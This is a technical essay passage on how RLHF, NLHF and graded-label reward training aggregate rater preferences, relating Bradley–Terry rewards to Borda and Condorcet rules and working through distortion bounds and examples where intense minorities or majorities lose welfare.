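RLHF starts from the same win probabilities as NLHF, but it first reduces them to one score per response. With only two responses, the fitted Bradley–Terry reward gives the higher score to whichever wins more than half of the comparisons, so in the 80/20 population with certain choices it favours M, as NLHF does. With three or more responses, a Bradley–Terry reward sometimes favours an intense minority when NLHF would favour the majority, although the reason has little to do with intensity.

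### Why the scores follow average win rates

A response's Borda score is its average win probability against the responses that raters compare it with. If developers have unlimited comparisons for one prompt, sample all pairs equally often, and let each response take any reward, the fitted Bradley–Terry rewards rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

The proof is short. For each rival z, raising r(y) improves the fit to the observed choices in proportion to P(y beats z) − σ(r(y) − r(z)), the observed win probability minus the predicted one. At the best fit these differences cancel out for every response, so

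average over z of P(y beats z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is y's Borda score. If we count a comparison of y with itself as a tie, the right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. So a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the ranking result for RLHF. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, follows the same order. Training gives the response with the highest Borda score the largest increase in probability relative to the starting model.

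Real reward models can't set each response's score independently of the others, because they score all responses with the same parameters, and this adds errors. According to a result that Halpern and colleagues review, for some populations a reward that is linear in fixed features of the text ranks one response above another even though every rater prefers the second. The Borda result describes the outcome of training when the model is flexible enough to reach it.

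### Two cases with a third response

In the first case, everyone picks the response they prefer, and raters compare all pairs equally often.

| Case 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Utility for 40% of people | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average utility | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Borda score | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so NLHF always selects A. B loses to A, but everyone prefers B to C, so B has a higher Borda score than A. The Bradley–Terry reward ranks B highest, and B's average utility is more than 50% higher than A's.

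The fitted scores put B about 0.31 above A, which implies that B would win 58% of their comparisons, but it actually wins 40%. No single list of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three win probabilities. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that training instead finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to them in KL divergence. Here that model ranks B above A even though A wins most of their comparisons, and average utility is higher as a result.

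The second case has the same 60–40 split between A and B.

| Case 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Utility for 40% of people | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.018 |
| Borda score | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Now both methods pick A, although B's average utility is eight times as high.

The difference comes from C. Everyone ranks C directly below B in case 1 and directly below A in case 2. When people choose with certainty, the gap between two Borda scores depends only on how many places apart people rank the two responses. In case 1, the minority ranks B two places above A and the majority ranks it one place below. Since 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6 × 1, B wins. In case 2, the majority ranks A two places above B and the minority ranks it one place below, so A wins easily. This happens even though the utility difference between A and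 B is only 0.05 for the majority and 0.95 for the minority.

So Borda measures gaps in rank, which depend on the responses in the sample. These gaps track intensity if people with a strong preference between two responses rank others in between, as the minority does in case 1, but this isn't guaranteed.

Noisier choices help both methods favour B. In case 1, the Bradley–Terry reward favours B at any choice sharpness β, while NLHF switches to A when β exceeds about 32. In case 2, NLHF switches at the same threshold, but the Bradley–Terry reward switches at about 24, so between 24 and 32 only RLHF sides with the mild majority.

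### How the sample of responses changes the winner

Developers can change the Borda winner by adding options to the comparisons, even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose everyone in the 80/20 population always chooses the option they prefer, and developers add four weaker versions of N. Everyone likes these less than N, but the minority still prefers them to M. M wins 80% of its comparisons with each of its five rivals. N wins 20% against M and 100% against its weaker versions, for an average of 84%, so N now gets the higher Bradley–Terry reward. With three weaker versions, M and N would tie. NLHF would choose M in all these cases.

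The extra versions help the minority whether or not it has much at stake. N would therefore also win if the minority's preference were mild, even though M would then be the better response.

Language models produce many variants of the same answer, so this kind of crowding is likely in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. If the five versions of N together had the same weight as M, M would again have the highest reward. The correction makes the reward less arbitrary but removes the minority's accidental advantage.

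Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a tiny change in sampling is enough. Two equally large groups rate three responses, with noisy choices:

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

When the third response makes up 2% of the sample and the other two share the rest equally, training favors the second, which has the highest average utility. Raising the third response's share to 4% makes training favor the first. More data would not change this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons. When all three responses are sampled equally, halving β makes training favor the second again.

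Borda scores also favour compromises. Halpern and colleagues describe this as rewarding breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and mention the old complaint that the rule favours bland options. B in case 1 is a good compromise, but in another example from Shirali and colleagues, the compromise has a lower average utility than either alternative. A third of people get utility 4 from a long summary, another third get 4 from a short one, and everyone gets 1 from a medium one. All other utilities are 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33, but the medium one has the highest Borda score. It wins just over half of its comparisons with each of the others, so NLHF chooses it too.

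The researchers find a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda winner was only the second or third choice of each political group, while average reward favoured "not at all likely". A modest change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons also changed the Borda winner. The survey did not measure intensity, so the researchers estimated each group's rewards from how often its members chose each answer. The contrast between Borda and average reward therefore depends on their model of choice.

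### Percentiles in place of utilities

If raters could report their utilities as numbers, developers could fit scores by least squares, choosing for each response the score with the smallest average squared distance from people's utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this method, utility regression, as a benchmark because it returns each response's average utility when there is enough data. It would put N above M in the 80/20 population and B above A in both three-response cases.

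With certain choices, Bradley–Terry training instead ranks responses by

average over people of (the response's percentile in that person's own ranking).

A response's percentile here is the share of sampled responses that the person likes less, with ties counting as half. Percentiles put each person's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1, so someone whose utilities run from 0 to 0.05 has as much influence as someone whose utilities run from 0 to 1.

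The conversion also shrinks extreme utilities. Suppose a person's utilities for the sampled responses follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Raising a response's utility from 0 to 1 lifts it from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Raising it from 3 to 10 adds only about a tenth of a percentile point, because the response already ranks above nearly all the others. Under regression, the second improvement would count seven times as much as the first.

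Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which each response is a number from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility equals its number. At 0.8 and above, a hidden coin flip makes the utility either twice the number or zero, so the average utility still equals the number, and 0.9 is better on average than 0.79.

Alternative 0.9 has a Borda score of only 0.50, against 0.89 for alternative 0.79, because half the time it is worthless and loses to nearly every other alternative. A standard reward model learned scores that closely matched the Borda scores but differed from average utility.

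An intense majority can also lose. In another of their examples, response a gives a utility of 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, b gives 3 to 90% and 1 to the others, and c gives everyone 2. The majority prefers a to both alternatives, so NLHF would choose it, and a also has the highest average utility, 6 against 2.8 for b. But b beats c by 90 to 10, which gives b a Borda score of 0.65 against 0.60 for a. The 60% would gain 7 by getting a instead of b, but Borda counts this as one place in the ranking.

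The underweighting hurts the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### How a small preference becomes a large reward

Borda scores settle the order of the rewards, but the gaps between rewards matter too, because training turns them into probabilities. With two responses, the Bradley–Terry fit matches the win probability P exactly, so

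r(M) − r(N) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

The reward gap between M and N is 1.39 when M wins 80% of comparisons, 4.60 at 99% and 6.91 at 99.9%, and it grows without limit as M's win rate approaches 100%. Suppose 999 people in 1,000 would gain 0.001 in utility from M, and the last would lose 1. The reward gap is 6.91 in M's favor, even though N has a very slightly higher average utility. If instead 60% would gain 1 from M and 40% would lose 0.01, M is better by about 0.6 on average, but the reward gap is only 0.41.

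RLHF with a KL penalty of weight λ then gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / λ). For two responses, this means

π*(M) / π*(N) = π_ref(M) / π_ref(N) × (P / (1 − P))^(1/λ).

If the starting model gives M and N equally often, the trained model gives M with these probabilities:

| M's win probability | Reward gap | λ = 1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 53.3% | 59.9% |
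| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 79.4% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 99.0% | over 99.999% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |

At λ = 0.1, the 80/20 population gets N about once in a million answers. B's rivals in case 1 also become rare, but less so. B's lead of 0.31 over A makes B about 21 times as common as A.

With no penalty, the policy always gives the response with the highest reward. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a 51–49 split, where a slightly higher reward is enough to shut out the other response. They call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse" and show that a KL penalty can also cause it, even with a perfect reward model. At λ = 1, for example, the output matches an 80–20 vote only if the starting model gives both responses equally often. If the starting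 model gives the minority response, N, 1% of the time, the trained model gives it 0.25% of the time.

They replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen to make the output match the reward model's preferences. On two small language models, this reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. With an exact match, the 80/20 population would get N a fifth of the time, for an average utility of 0.072. That is better than the 0.04 from never giving N but well below the 0.20 from always giving it. N's share would still be a fifth if the minority hardly cared.

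Other methods limit the reward gap itself. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Shirali and colleagues point out that this method uses the Borda score directly as its objective. Since a Borda score is an average of probabilities, two responses' scores can differ by at most 1. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) keeps the Bradley–Terry form but adds a penalty that restrains the gap as the fitted probability nears 1. Both changes stop near-unanimity from producing enormous rewards, but they don't distinguish a near-unanimous mild preference from a near-unanimous strong one.

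### What majority-vote labels do

Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which turns every win probability into 0 or 1 before training starts. A response's Borda score is then the share of its rivals it beats by majority. Ranking responses by that share is a different voting rule, called the Copeland rule.

In case 1, A beats both rivals and moves to the top, so average utility falls from 0.97 to 0.60. Five raters per pair are enough to put A first, while three would leave B ahead. With five raters drawn at random, A wins the majority vote against B about 68% of the time, up from 60%, and A's Borda score rises to 0.68 while B's drops to 0.66.

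In case 2, A stays on top, and B falls to last place because C beats it by 60 to 40.

Majority voting also widens the reward gaps. With three raters per pair, an 80% win probability becomes 90%, and the gap between M and N rises from 1.39 to 2.15. With a very large panel, the majority labels all agree, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. In practice, penalizing large scores or stopping training early keeps it finite.

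### Should a reward model follow the majority?

Voting theorists often require a rule to be Condorcet consistent, meaning that it ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one. A related requirement, majority consistency, says that a response must come first if more than half of the voters put it first. Bradley–Terry training violates both in case 1. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works so well in practice when it violates such basic requirements.

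They answer that usually only one person labels each pair, so every win probability in the dataset is 0 or 1, as it is after a majority vote. They prove that the fitted reward then ranks the dataset's Condorcet winner first, and that if all the labels are consistent with a single ranking, the reward reproduces it. They recommend taking the majority vote when several people label each pair, and prove that this also satisfies majority consistency.

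But when each pair has only one label, that label can differ from the population's majority preference. Suppose a different randomly drawn person labels each pair in case 1. A, the population's Condorcet winner, wins both of its comparisons and comes first only 36% of the time. B beats A and comes first 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same score. The reward is Condorcet consistent with its dataset in every case. A reward model trained on many similar prompts, each with a single label, would probably average out this sampling noise and move back towards the population's Borda ranking. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency of current practice "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labelling.

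There are still good reasons to want Condorcet consistency. With it, adding weaker versions of N could not stop M from winning in the 80/20 population, and raters would have less to gain from one kind of lying. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences. In case 1, if the majority pretended to like C more than B, B's score would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and A would win. Each majority member would gain 0.05, and each minority member would lose 1.

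Condorcet consistency can be a poor guide to average utility, though, even when nobody cares more than anyone else. Suppose that in case 1 everyone instead gets 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their third. A then averages 0.6 and B averages 0.7, the same as their Borda scores. When each step down the ranking lowers utility by the same amount for everyone, Borda always agrees with average utility, so choosing the Condorcet winner can never do better and may do worse. With unequal steps, either rule can be better. Borda does better in case 1, the Condorcet winner does better in the example with a, b and c, and both choose badly in case 2.

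## How much average welfare can be lost without intensity data?

In the 80/20 population, a method that follows the head count delivers a fifth of the average utility it could have delivered. In the 51–49 example, NLHF delivers about a thousandth. These figures depend on the utilities in the examples, so researchers look for a limit that holds for every population. They call it distortion:

distortion = the largest possible value of (best achievable average utility ÷ average utility the method delivers).

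A method with distortion 1 always picks the response with the highest average welfare, while one with distortion 3 always achieves at least a third of that average.

### When voters never make mistakes

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to compare voting rules. In their model, voters have utilities but submit only rankings, which reflect those utilities without error. If utilities can be anything, a bare majority may care arbitrarily little compared with the minority, so distortion has no upper limit. Voting theorists therefore usually assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1.

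With two options, majority rule then does fairly well. Everyone in the majority gets at least 0.5 from the winner, so the winner's average utility is at least 0.25. The loser's is at most 0.75, which gives a distortion of 3.

With more options, the guarantee can disappear. Suppose a third of voters love A, a third love C and a third love D. Everyone ranks W second, but it is worth almost nothing to anyone. W beats each rival by two to one, so it is the Condorcet winner, and it also has the highest Borda score. A, C and D each have an average utility of about a third, while W's can be as close to zero as we like. Borda and every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner therefore have infinite distortion.

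Alipour and Goyal (2026) point out in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that plurality has the best distortion among rules that always name a single winner, even though it counts only first choices and lets similar candidates split their vote. Its distortion still grows with the square of the number of options. Rules that pick the winner by lottery can do better, but their distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of that number. These limits give no useful guarantee for a language model, because they grow with the number of possible responses.

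### A population whose votes reveal nothing

Gölz and colleagues get a finite limit by assuming that raters follow the logistic choice rule, with utilities between 0 and 1 and the same β for everyone. Each rater is drawn independently at random from the population and compares one or a few pairs of responses to a single prompt. The number of raters grows indefinitely, so any remaining loss comes from what the comparisons leave out, not from having too few comparisons.

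Some loss does remain. To prove it, they construct a population in which every comparison is a coin flip. A minority, making up a share q of people, gets utility 1 from response a and 0 from all the others. Everyone else gets a tiny utility ε from each of the other responses and 0 from a. The other responses are equally good for everyone, so comparisons between them split evenly. Comparisons with a also split evenly if the minority's extra votes for a exactly cancel the majority's extra votes against it:

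q × (σ(β) − ½) = (1 − q) × (σ(βε) − ½).

At β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the minority is about 2.5% of people. Its members pick response a over its rival 99.3% of the time, while the others pick the rival 51.2% of the time. The average utility is 0.0247 for a and 0.0098 for every other response.

No method can do better than guess which response is a from these data, because the comparisons would still be coin flips if a different response were special. With 100 responses, a guess is right once in 100 tries on average.

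The loss from choosing another response is the ratio of the two averages, q / ((1 − q)ε). Substituting from the equation above gives

(σ(βε) − ½) / (ε × (σ(β) − ½)).

As ε shrinks, σ(βε) − ½ approaches βε/4, because the logistic curve has slope ¼ at zero. Since σ(β) − ½ equals ½ × (1 − e^(−β)) / (1 + e^(−β)), the ratio approaches

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10. For larger β, it is almost exactly β/2.

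The formula measures how much the logistic curve bends between gaps of 0 and 1. If the curve were straight, it would not saturate and the ratio would be 1.

The number of responses matters because a random guess is less likely to pick the best one when there are many. At β = 5, a method choosing at random between two tied responses would lose a factor of only 1.43. With ten responses the factor is 2.20, and with 100 it is 2.50.

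The 80/20 population comes close to this limit. At a β of about 10.2, M and N tie even though N's average utility is five times M's, and the formula gives a limit of 5.11. Just above that β, a method that follows the majority loses nearly as much as it could in any population.

### What several comparisons per rater would change

The coin-flip argument assumes that each rater makes one comparison. If the same person compares a with two other responses, the two answers are related, because a member of the minority almost certainly picks a both times. At β = 5 and ε = 0.01, if each person's choices are independent of one another, a wins both comparisons for 25.6% of raters, compared with 25% for two coin flips. A method that tracked who gave which answer could detect the difference with about 20,000 raters.

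Two comparisons per rater would still not show whether to choose a. Suppose the population is reversed, so that 2.5% of people get 1 from every response except a, and the rest get 0.01 from a and nothing from the others. Now a is the worst response, but it again wins both comparisons for 25.6% of raters and loses both for 25.6%. The pairs of answers show that some people feel strongly about a, but not whether they love or hate it. Three comparisons per rater distinguish the two populations. In the original, a wins all three for 13.7% of raters and loses all three for 13.1%, while in the reverse it wins all three for 13.1% and loses all three for 13.7%.

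Standard RLHF and NLHF pool the votes, so they cannot use this information. Gölz and colleagues also show that one common requirement prevents a method from using it, however many comparisons each person gives. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses to every other response in a head-to-head majority comparison. The requirement is that a method choose a Condorcet loser no more often than random selection would. If we raise the majority's utility for the other responses very slightly, a narrowly loses every comparison. The method must then avoid a nearly all the time, even if the data show exactly how much a matters to the minority.

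In this population, a method can maximize average utility only by choosing a Condorcet loser, which voting theorists generally regard as a defect in a method.

### How NLHF reaches the limit

NLHF never loses more than this unavoidable factor. The proof bounds the logistic curve with two straight lines. Let s = σ(β) − ½, which is how far above 50% a gap of 1 raises someone's chance of picking their favourite.

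For a person who prefers x to y, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/4. For a person who prefers y, it lies below the straight line that joins its value at a gap of −1 to its value at 0, which has slope s. Since s is never larger than β/4 and utilities are never negative, both cases satisfy

chance of picking x − ½ ≤ (β/4) × u(x) − s × u(y).

Averaging over everyone gives

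P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ (β/4) × (average utility of x) − s × (average utility of y).

If x wins at least half the time, the left side is at least zero, so the average utility of y is at most β/(4s) times that of x, the same factor as before.

The inequality also holds when two policies draw x and y at random. The NLHF policy is an equilibrium, so it wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Its average utility is therefore lower than that policy's by at most this factor. No method that receives one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee a smaller loss for every population.

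The proof doesn't depend on how often raters see each pair, provided they see all of them. It also works if developers allow only policies within some KL divergence of the starting model, because the best allowed policy is then one of the opponents. With a KL penalty, the guarantee compares the trained policy with policies at least as close to the starting model.

The guarantee therefore ignores any welfare lost to the penalty itself. In the 80/20 population, when choices are certain and the penalty weight is 0.1, NLHF starts from an even split and ends up giving M 95.3% of the time. A policy that moved equally far in the other direction would have an average utility of 0.192 instead of 0.048. Distortion measures this fourfold gap. It leaves out any further gain from a weaker penalty, and a heavy enough penalty makes every method look good because no policy can move far.

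These results also assume accurate win probabilities. The finite-sample version of the theorem needs far more comparisons than the square of the number of responses, even when raters see all responses equally often. For one prompt with 1,000 possible responses, that is well over a million comparisons. Real datasets have far fewer and rely on the preference model to generalise.

### What RLHF can lose without a KL penalty

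Without a KL penalty, RLHF chooses the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues first showed that its distortion is at most the square of NLHF's. Alipour and Goyal then showed that it is at most twice NLHF's, which is a tighter bound once β exceeds about 3.8. The better of these upper bounds and the lower bound proved by Gölz and colleagues together leave a fairly narrow range.

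| β | NLHF, and the unavoidable minimum | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |

RLHF does worse because it may rank two responses mainly by how each does against a third. The following population, based on the construction behind the lower bound, has β = 10. Nearly all comparisons involve response b.

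| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.3% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 90.9% | 0 | 0 | just over 0.01 |
| Average utility | 0.076 | 0.048 | 0.010 |

Response a ties with b, while c narrowly beats b. If b appears often enough in the comparisons, RLHF gives c the highest reward, although a's average utility is eight times c's. Response a would beat c in 52% of direct comparisons, so NLHF would never choose c. But RLHF gives that comparison little weight because raters rarely see a and c together.

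Training on majority-vote labels, which amounts to the Copeland rule when panels are large, has nearly the same worst case. The Copeland winner must beat either the best response or a response that beats it, since otherwise the best response would beat more rivals. Applying the NLHF bound to each of two contests would allow the loss to be squared, but Alipour and Goyal prove that it at most doubles. They also show that some of the gap between Copeland and NLHF is unavoidable for rules that always choose a single response. Any such rule that uses only pairwise margins, rounded to a fixed precision, has a distortion of at least about 0.625β when β is large. NLHF achieves 0.5β because it can mix responses.

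Mixing responses in proportion to their support is much riskier. Suppose 100 equal groups each have their own favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise response is worth 0.9 to everyone. If people almost always choose the response they value most, a policy that gives a randomly picked person's favourite has an average utility of 0.01, while always giving the compromise would deliver 0.9. Alipour and Goyal use this kind of population to show that the loss can grow in proportion to the number of responses.

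### When RLHF favours a tiny minority

Under a limit on KL divergence, NLHF keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's loss can grow exponentially with β. In the example that Gölz and colleagues use to prove this, RLHF gives a very small group what it wants, and everyone else loses a lot of welfare. This is the opposite of the error in the 80/20 population.

At β = 10, the example looks like this:

| | a | b | c |
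|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the majority | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for about 1 person in 2,200 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.10 | 0.00045 | almost 1 |
| Wins per 10,000 comparisons with c | 3.5 | 5.0 | |

Almost all comparisons involve c. The majority prefers a to b, but it likes c so much more than either that both lose to c nearly every time, and a beats c only slightly more often than b does. The tiny minority almost always picks b over c, which adds more wins for b than the majority's preference adds for a. The reward model therefore scores b above a, even though raters comparing the two directly would choose a 73% of the time.

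This would do no harm if the trained model could give c, which has the highest reward and is by far the best response. But the starting model in the example almost never gives c and splits its output evenly between a and b. The KL limit lets training shift output freely between a and b but keeps c out of reach. RLHF then gives b nearly all the time and delivers about 1/220 of the average utility of a. The same construction gives a loss of about threefold at β = 5 and 22,000-fold at β = 15. NLHF would choose a, since a beats b in a pairwise comparison.

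Saturation causes this error too. The reward model fails to capture the majority's preference between a and b because it infers that preference from two lopsided comparisons with c.

The example needs a very unusual starting model. With a KL penalty of weight λ = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of c over b by about 10^33, so c remains less likely than b only if the starting model gives it less than about 10^-33 times b's probability. A single long response can easily be that improbable, but c stands for a whole kind of response, one that nearly everyone wants and that fills the comparison data. It would be strange for a model to be so unlikely to produce anything of that kind.

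### The reply: mismatched data cause the exponential loss

Gölz and colleagues noted that their example relies on comparison data very different from the starting model's output, and they left open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. In a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered this question for RLHF with reward clipping, which caps how extreme the learned rewards can be. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

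The number B measures the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model's output. It is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of a response's frequency in the data to its frequency in the model's output. In what the paper calls a representative regime, the worst-case loss is proportional to β × B, up to logarithmic factors. When the data and the model's output have the same distribution, the loss is of order β, so RLHF matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant.

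Because B is a logarithm, ordinary mismatches reduce average welfare only slightly. If no response is more than ten times as common in one distribution as in the other, B is about 2.3, and a hundredfold difference only doubles it. For c to have a starting probability of one in 10^37 and still dominate the comparisons, B would have to be about 85. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and presents the results as theoretical support for RLHF.

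The reply makes the exponential example much less worrying for developers who collect comparisons on responses from the model they are about to train. Developers who reuse comparisons of other models' responses have more reason for concern. But the reply does not help the intense minority in the 80/20 population. It still leaves a loss of order β, and when the starting model gives two responses equally often, RLHF and NLHF favour M at the same values of β.

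The Borda results also assume that developers draw the two responses in each comparison independently. If some responses are paired with each other more often than chance would produce, Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's welfare loss has no limit at any β, while NLHF's guarantee still holds. They raise this as a concern about LM Arena, which ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Its top-ranked model could in principle be far less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one, though the theorem shows only that such cases exist and doesn't establish that LM Arena is one.

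### Who bears the loss, and how large it is

NLHF has the best possible worst-case guarantee, but it can still harm intense minorities. The guarantee allows the fivefold loss in the 80/20 population at β = 10.5, where each member of the minority loses one unit of utility and everyone else gains 0.05. A method that leaned towards N would do better in this population but lose more than NLHF in another.

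The ratio can also be low when the result is one-sided. Suppose the minority's gap in the 80/20 population were 0.15 instead of 1. M's average utility would then be 0.04 and N's 0.03, so always giving M would maximize average utility, with no loss. But each minority member would still lose three times as much as each majority member gained. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for successful alignment, and suggest extending their framework to measures of fairness. Guaranteeing something to each group separately requires different methods.

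The ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts. If both responses were worth an extra 0.5 to everyone in the 80/20 population, nobody would vote differently and the minority would lose as much as before. But the averages would be 0.54 and 0.70, so the fivefold loss would shrink to 1.3-fold. The ratios are worst when the method's choice is worth almost nothing to anyone.

The largest ratio therefore doesn't give the largest loss in average utility. In the coin-flip population at β = 5, a 2.53-fold loss is a difference of only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, because just 2.5% of people care much about response a. Choosing ε to maximize the difference instead raises it to about 0.21. The majority then gets a utility of 0.35 from the other responses, the minority makes up 42% of people, and the ratio is only about 2.

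### How large is β?

All these limits depend on β, which nobody has measured on the required scale. Gölz and colleagues suggest imagining a rater who compares the best possible response with the worst. If the rater picks the wrong one 1% of the time, β is ln(99), or about 4.6, and NLHF's distortion is about 2.34, which they consider quite a reasonable guarantee. An error rate of 10% would lower the distortion to 1.37, and a rate of one in a million would raise it to 6.9.

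The scale has to cover everyone's largest stakes, so if a few people have far more at stake than anyone else, their gap is 1 and ordinary preferences occupy a small part of the scale. In the small repeat-judgment study of ChatGPT answers, people who called a response slightly better seemed to pick it about 71% of the time, which implies a β × gap of about 0.9. If the largest preference in the population is 20 times as strong, as in the 80/20 population, β is about 18 and the guarantee weakens to a ninefold loss. Answers from ten people are too few to settle the value of β, but 18 is as plausible as 4.6.

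Errors on obvious choices may also have nothing to do with utility. Suppose raters click the wrong button 1% of the time, whatever the stakes, and otherwise always pick their favourite. On a comparison between the best and worst responses, they would look like logistic raters with β = 4.6. But when the preference for M is only 0.05, logistic raters with that β would pick M 56% of the time, while these raters would pick it 99% of the time. In the 80/20 population, M would win 79.4% of comparisons, and NLHF would lose a factor of five in average welfare, more than twice the guaranteed limit of 2.34.

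## What happens when raters are asked how strongly they care?

Developers can ask raters how strongly they prefer a response instead of inferring it from noisy votes. Raters can answer with a grade from "slightly better" to "much better", a score for each response, or an amount of money or points. If everyone in the 80/20 population answered honestly and in the same units, 80 people would report 0.05 for M and 20 would report 1 for N, so N would win with a total of 20 to M's 4. Real answers come in cruder units, and training often uses them in ways that still let the majority win.

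### Graded labels

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses. Annotators had to call one response slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not declare a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid.

Ordinary Bradley–Terry training adjusts the scores to reduce −log σ(d) for each vote, where d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Developers have added the grade to this formula in several ways. In *Llama 2* (2023), researchers at Meta subtracted a margin from d and made it larger for higher grades, so a strong preference requires a wider gap in scores. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by the grade, in effect counting a strong preference several times. Other developers use soft labels, which convert the grade into a probability that the chosen response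 wins, for example 95% for a strong preference and 75% for a slight one.

Suppose each majority member in the 80/20 population calls M slightly better (grade 1) and each minority member calls N much better (grade 3). The table shows M's lead over N in the fitted scores. The last column shows the lead if minority members also call N only slightly better.

| Training method | Loss for each vote | M's lead, intense minority | M's lead, mild minority |
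|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | −log σ(d) | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Margin | −log σ(d − grade) | 2.11 | 2.15 |
| Scaled loss | −grade × log σ(d) | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Soft labels | fit to a 95% or 75% win | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Regression on grades | (d − grade)² | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Regression on true utility gaps | (d − gap)² | −0.16 | 0.03 |

The rows use different units, but a positive lead always means that M scores higher. Only regression on the true gaps gives the correct result for both populations.

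The margin barely reflects how strongly the minority cares. The logistic loss limits how hard one vote can pull on the scores, and the 20 votes for N are already close to that limit because the model scores M higher. Raising their margin from 1 to 3 cuts M's lead by only 0.04, and no margin is large enough to put N ahead. Margins do more where raters agree. The Llama 2 paper reports that margins improved accuracy mostly on pairs with a clear winner and pushed scores towards the extremes.

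The scaled loss gives stronger preferences more weight, but the scale is too short. The strongest grade counts three times as much as the weakest, so 80 raters with a slight preference contribute 80 points, while 20 raters with the strongest preference contribute 60. A minority outnumbered by more than three to one therefore loses to a majority with a slight preference, however much the minority has at stake.

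These weights are also arbitrary. There is no basis for treating "much better" as three times as large as "slightly better", and two people may mean different things by the same grade. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) calls the margin, scaling and soft-label methods ad hoc because none of them rests on a model of how people choose a grade. The paper estimates the scores together with thresholds on the score gap, such as the point where "slightly better" becomes "better". On held-out data, its model predicted the grade to within one step for 72.5% of pairs, compared with 48.7% for the best reward model trained with the older losses and given thresholds afterwards.

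In the paper's robustness test, shifting some or all of the labels by one grade left average benchmark accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels, because the thresholds shifted too. The model therefore depends on the order of the grades, not their names. It also uses the same thresholds for every rater, so it can't distinguish a rater who cares more from one who says "much better" more freely.

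An intense dissenter's grade may not reach the training data. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar grades for each pair and averaged them. They dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3, or if the average rounded to zero. These steps raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.489 to 0.878.

Suppose two annotators call response M slightly better and a third calls response N much better. Adding the grades would favour N by 3 to 2, but the filter removes the pair. If four annotators slightly prefer M and one strongly prefers N, the filter discards the strong grade and records a slight preference for M. Discarding that grade makes sense if the dissenter misread the responses. But if the dissenter is the only low-income student among the annotators, the filter removes the information that grades could have added.

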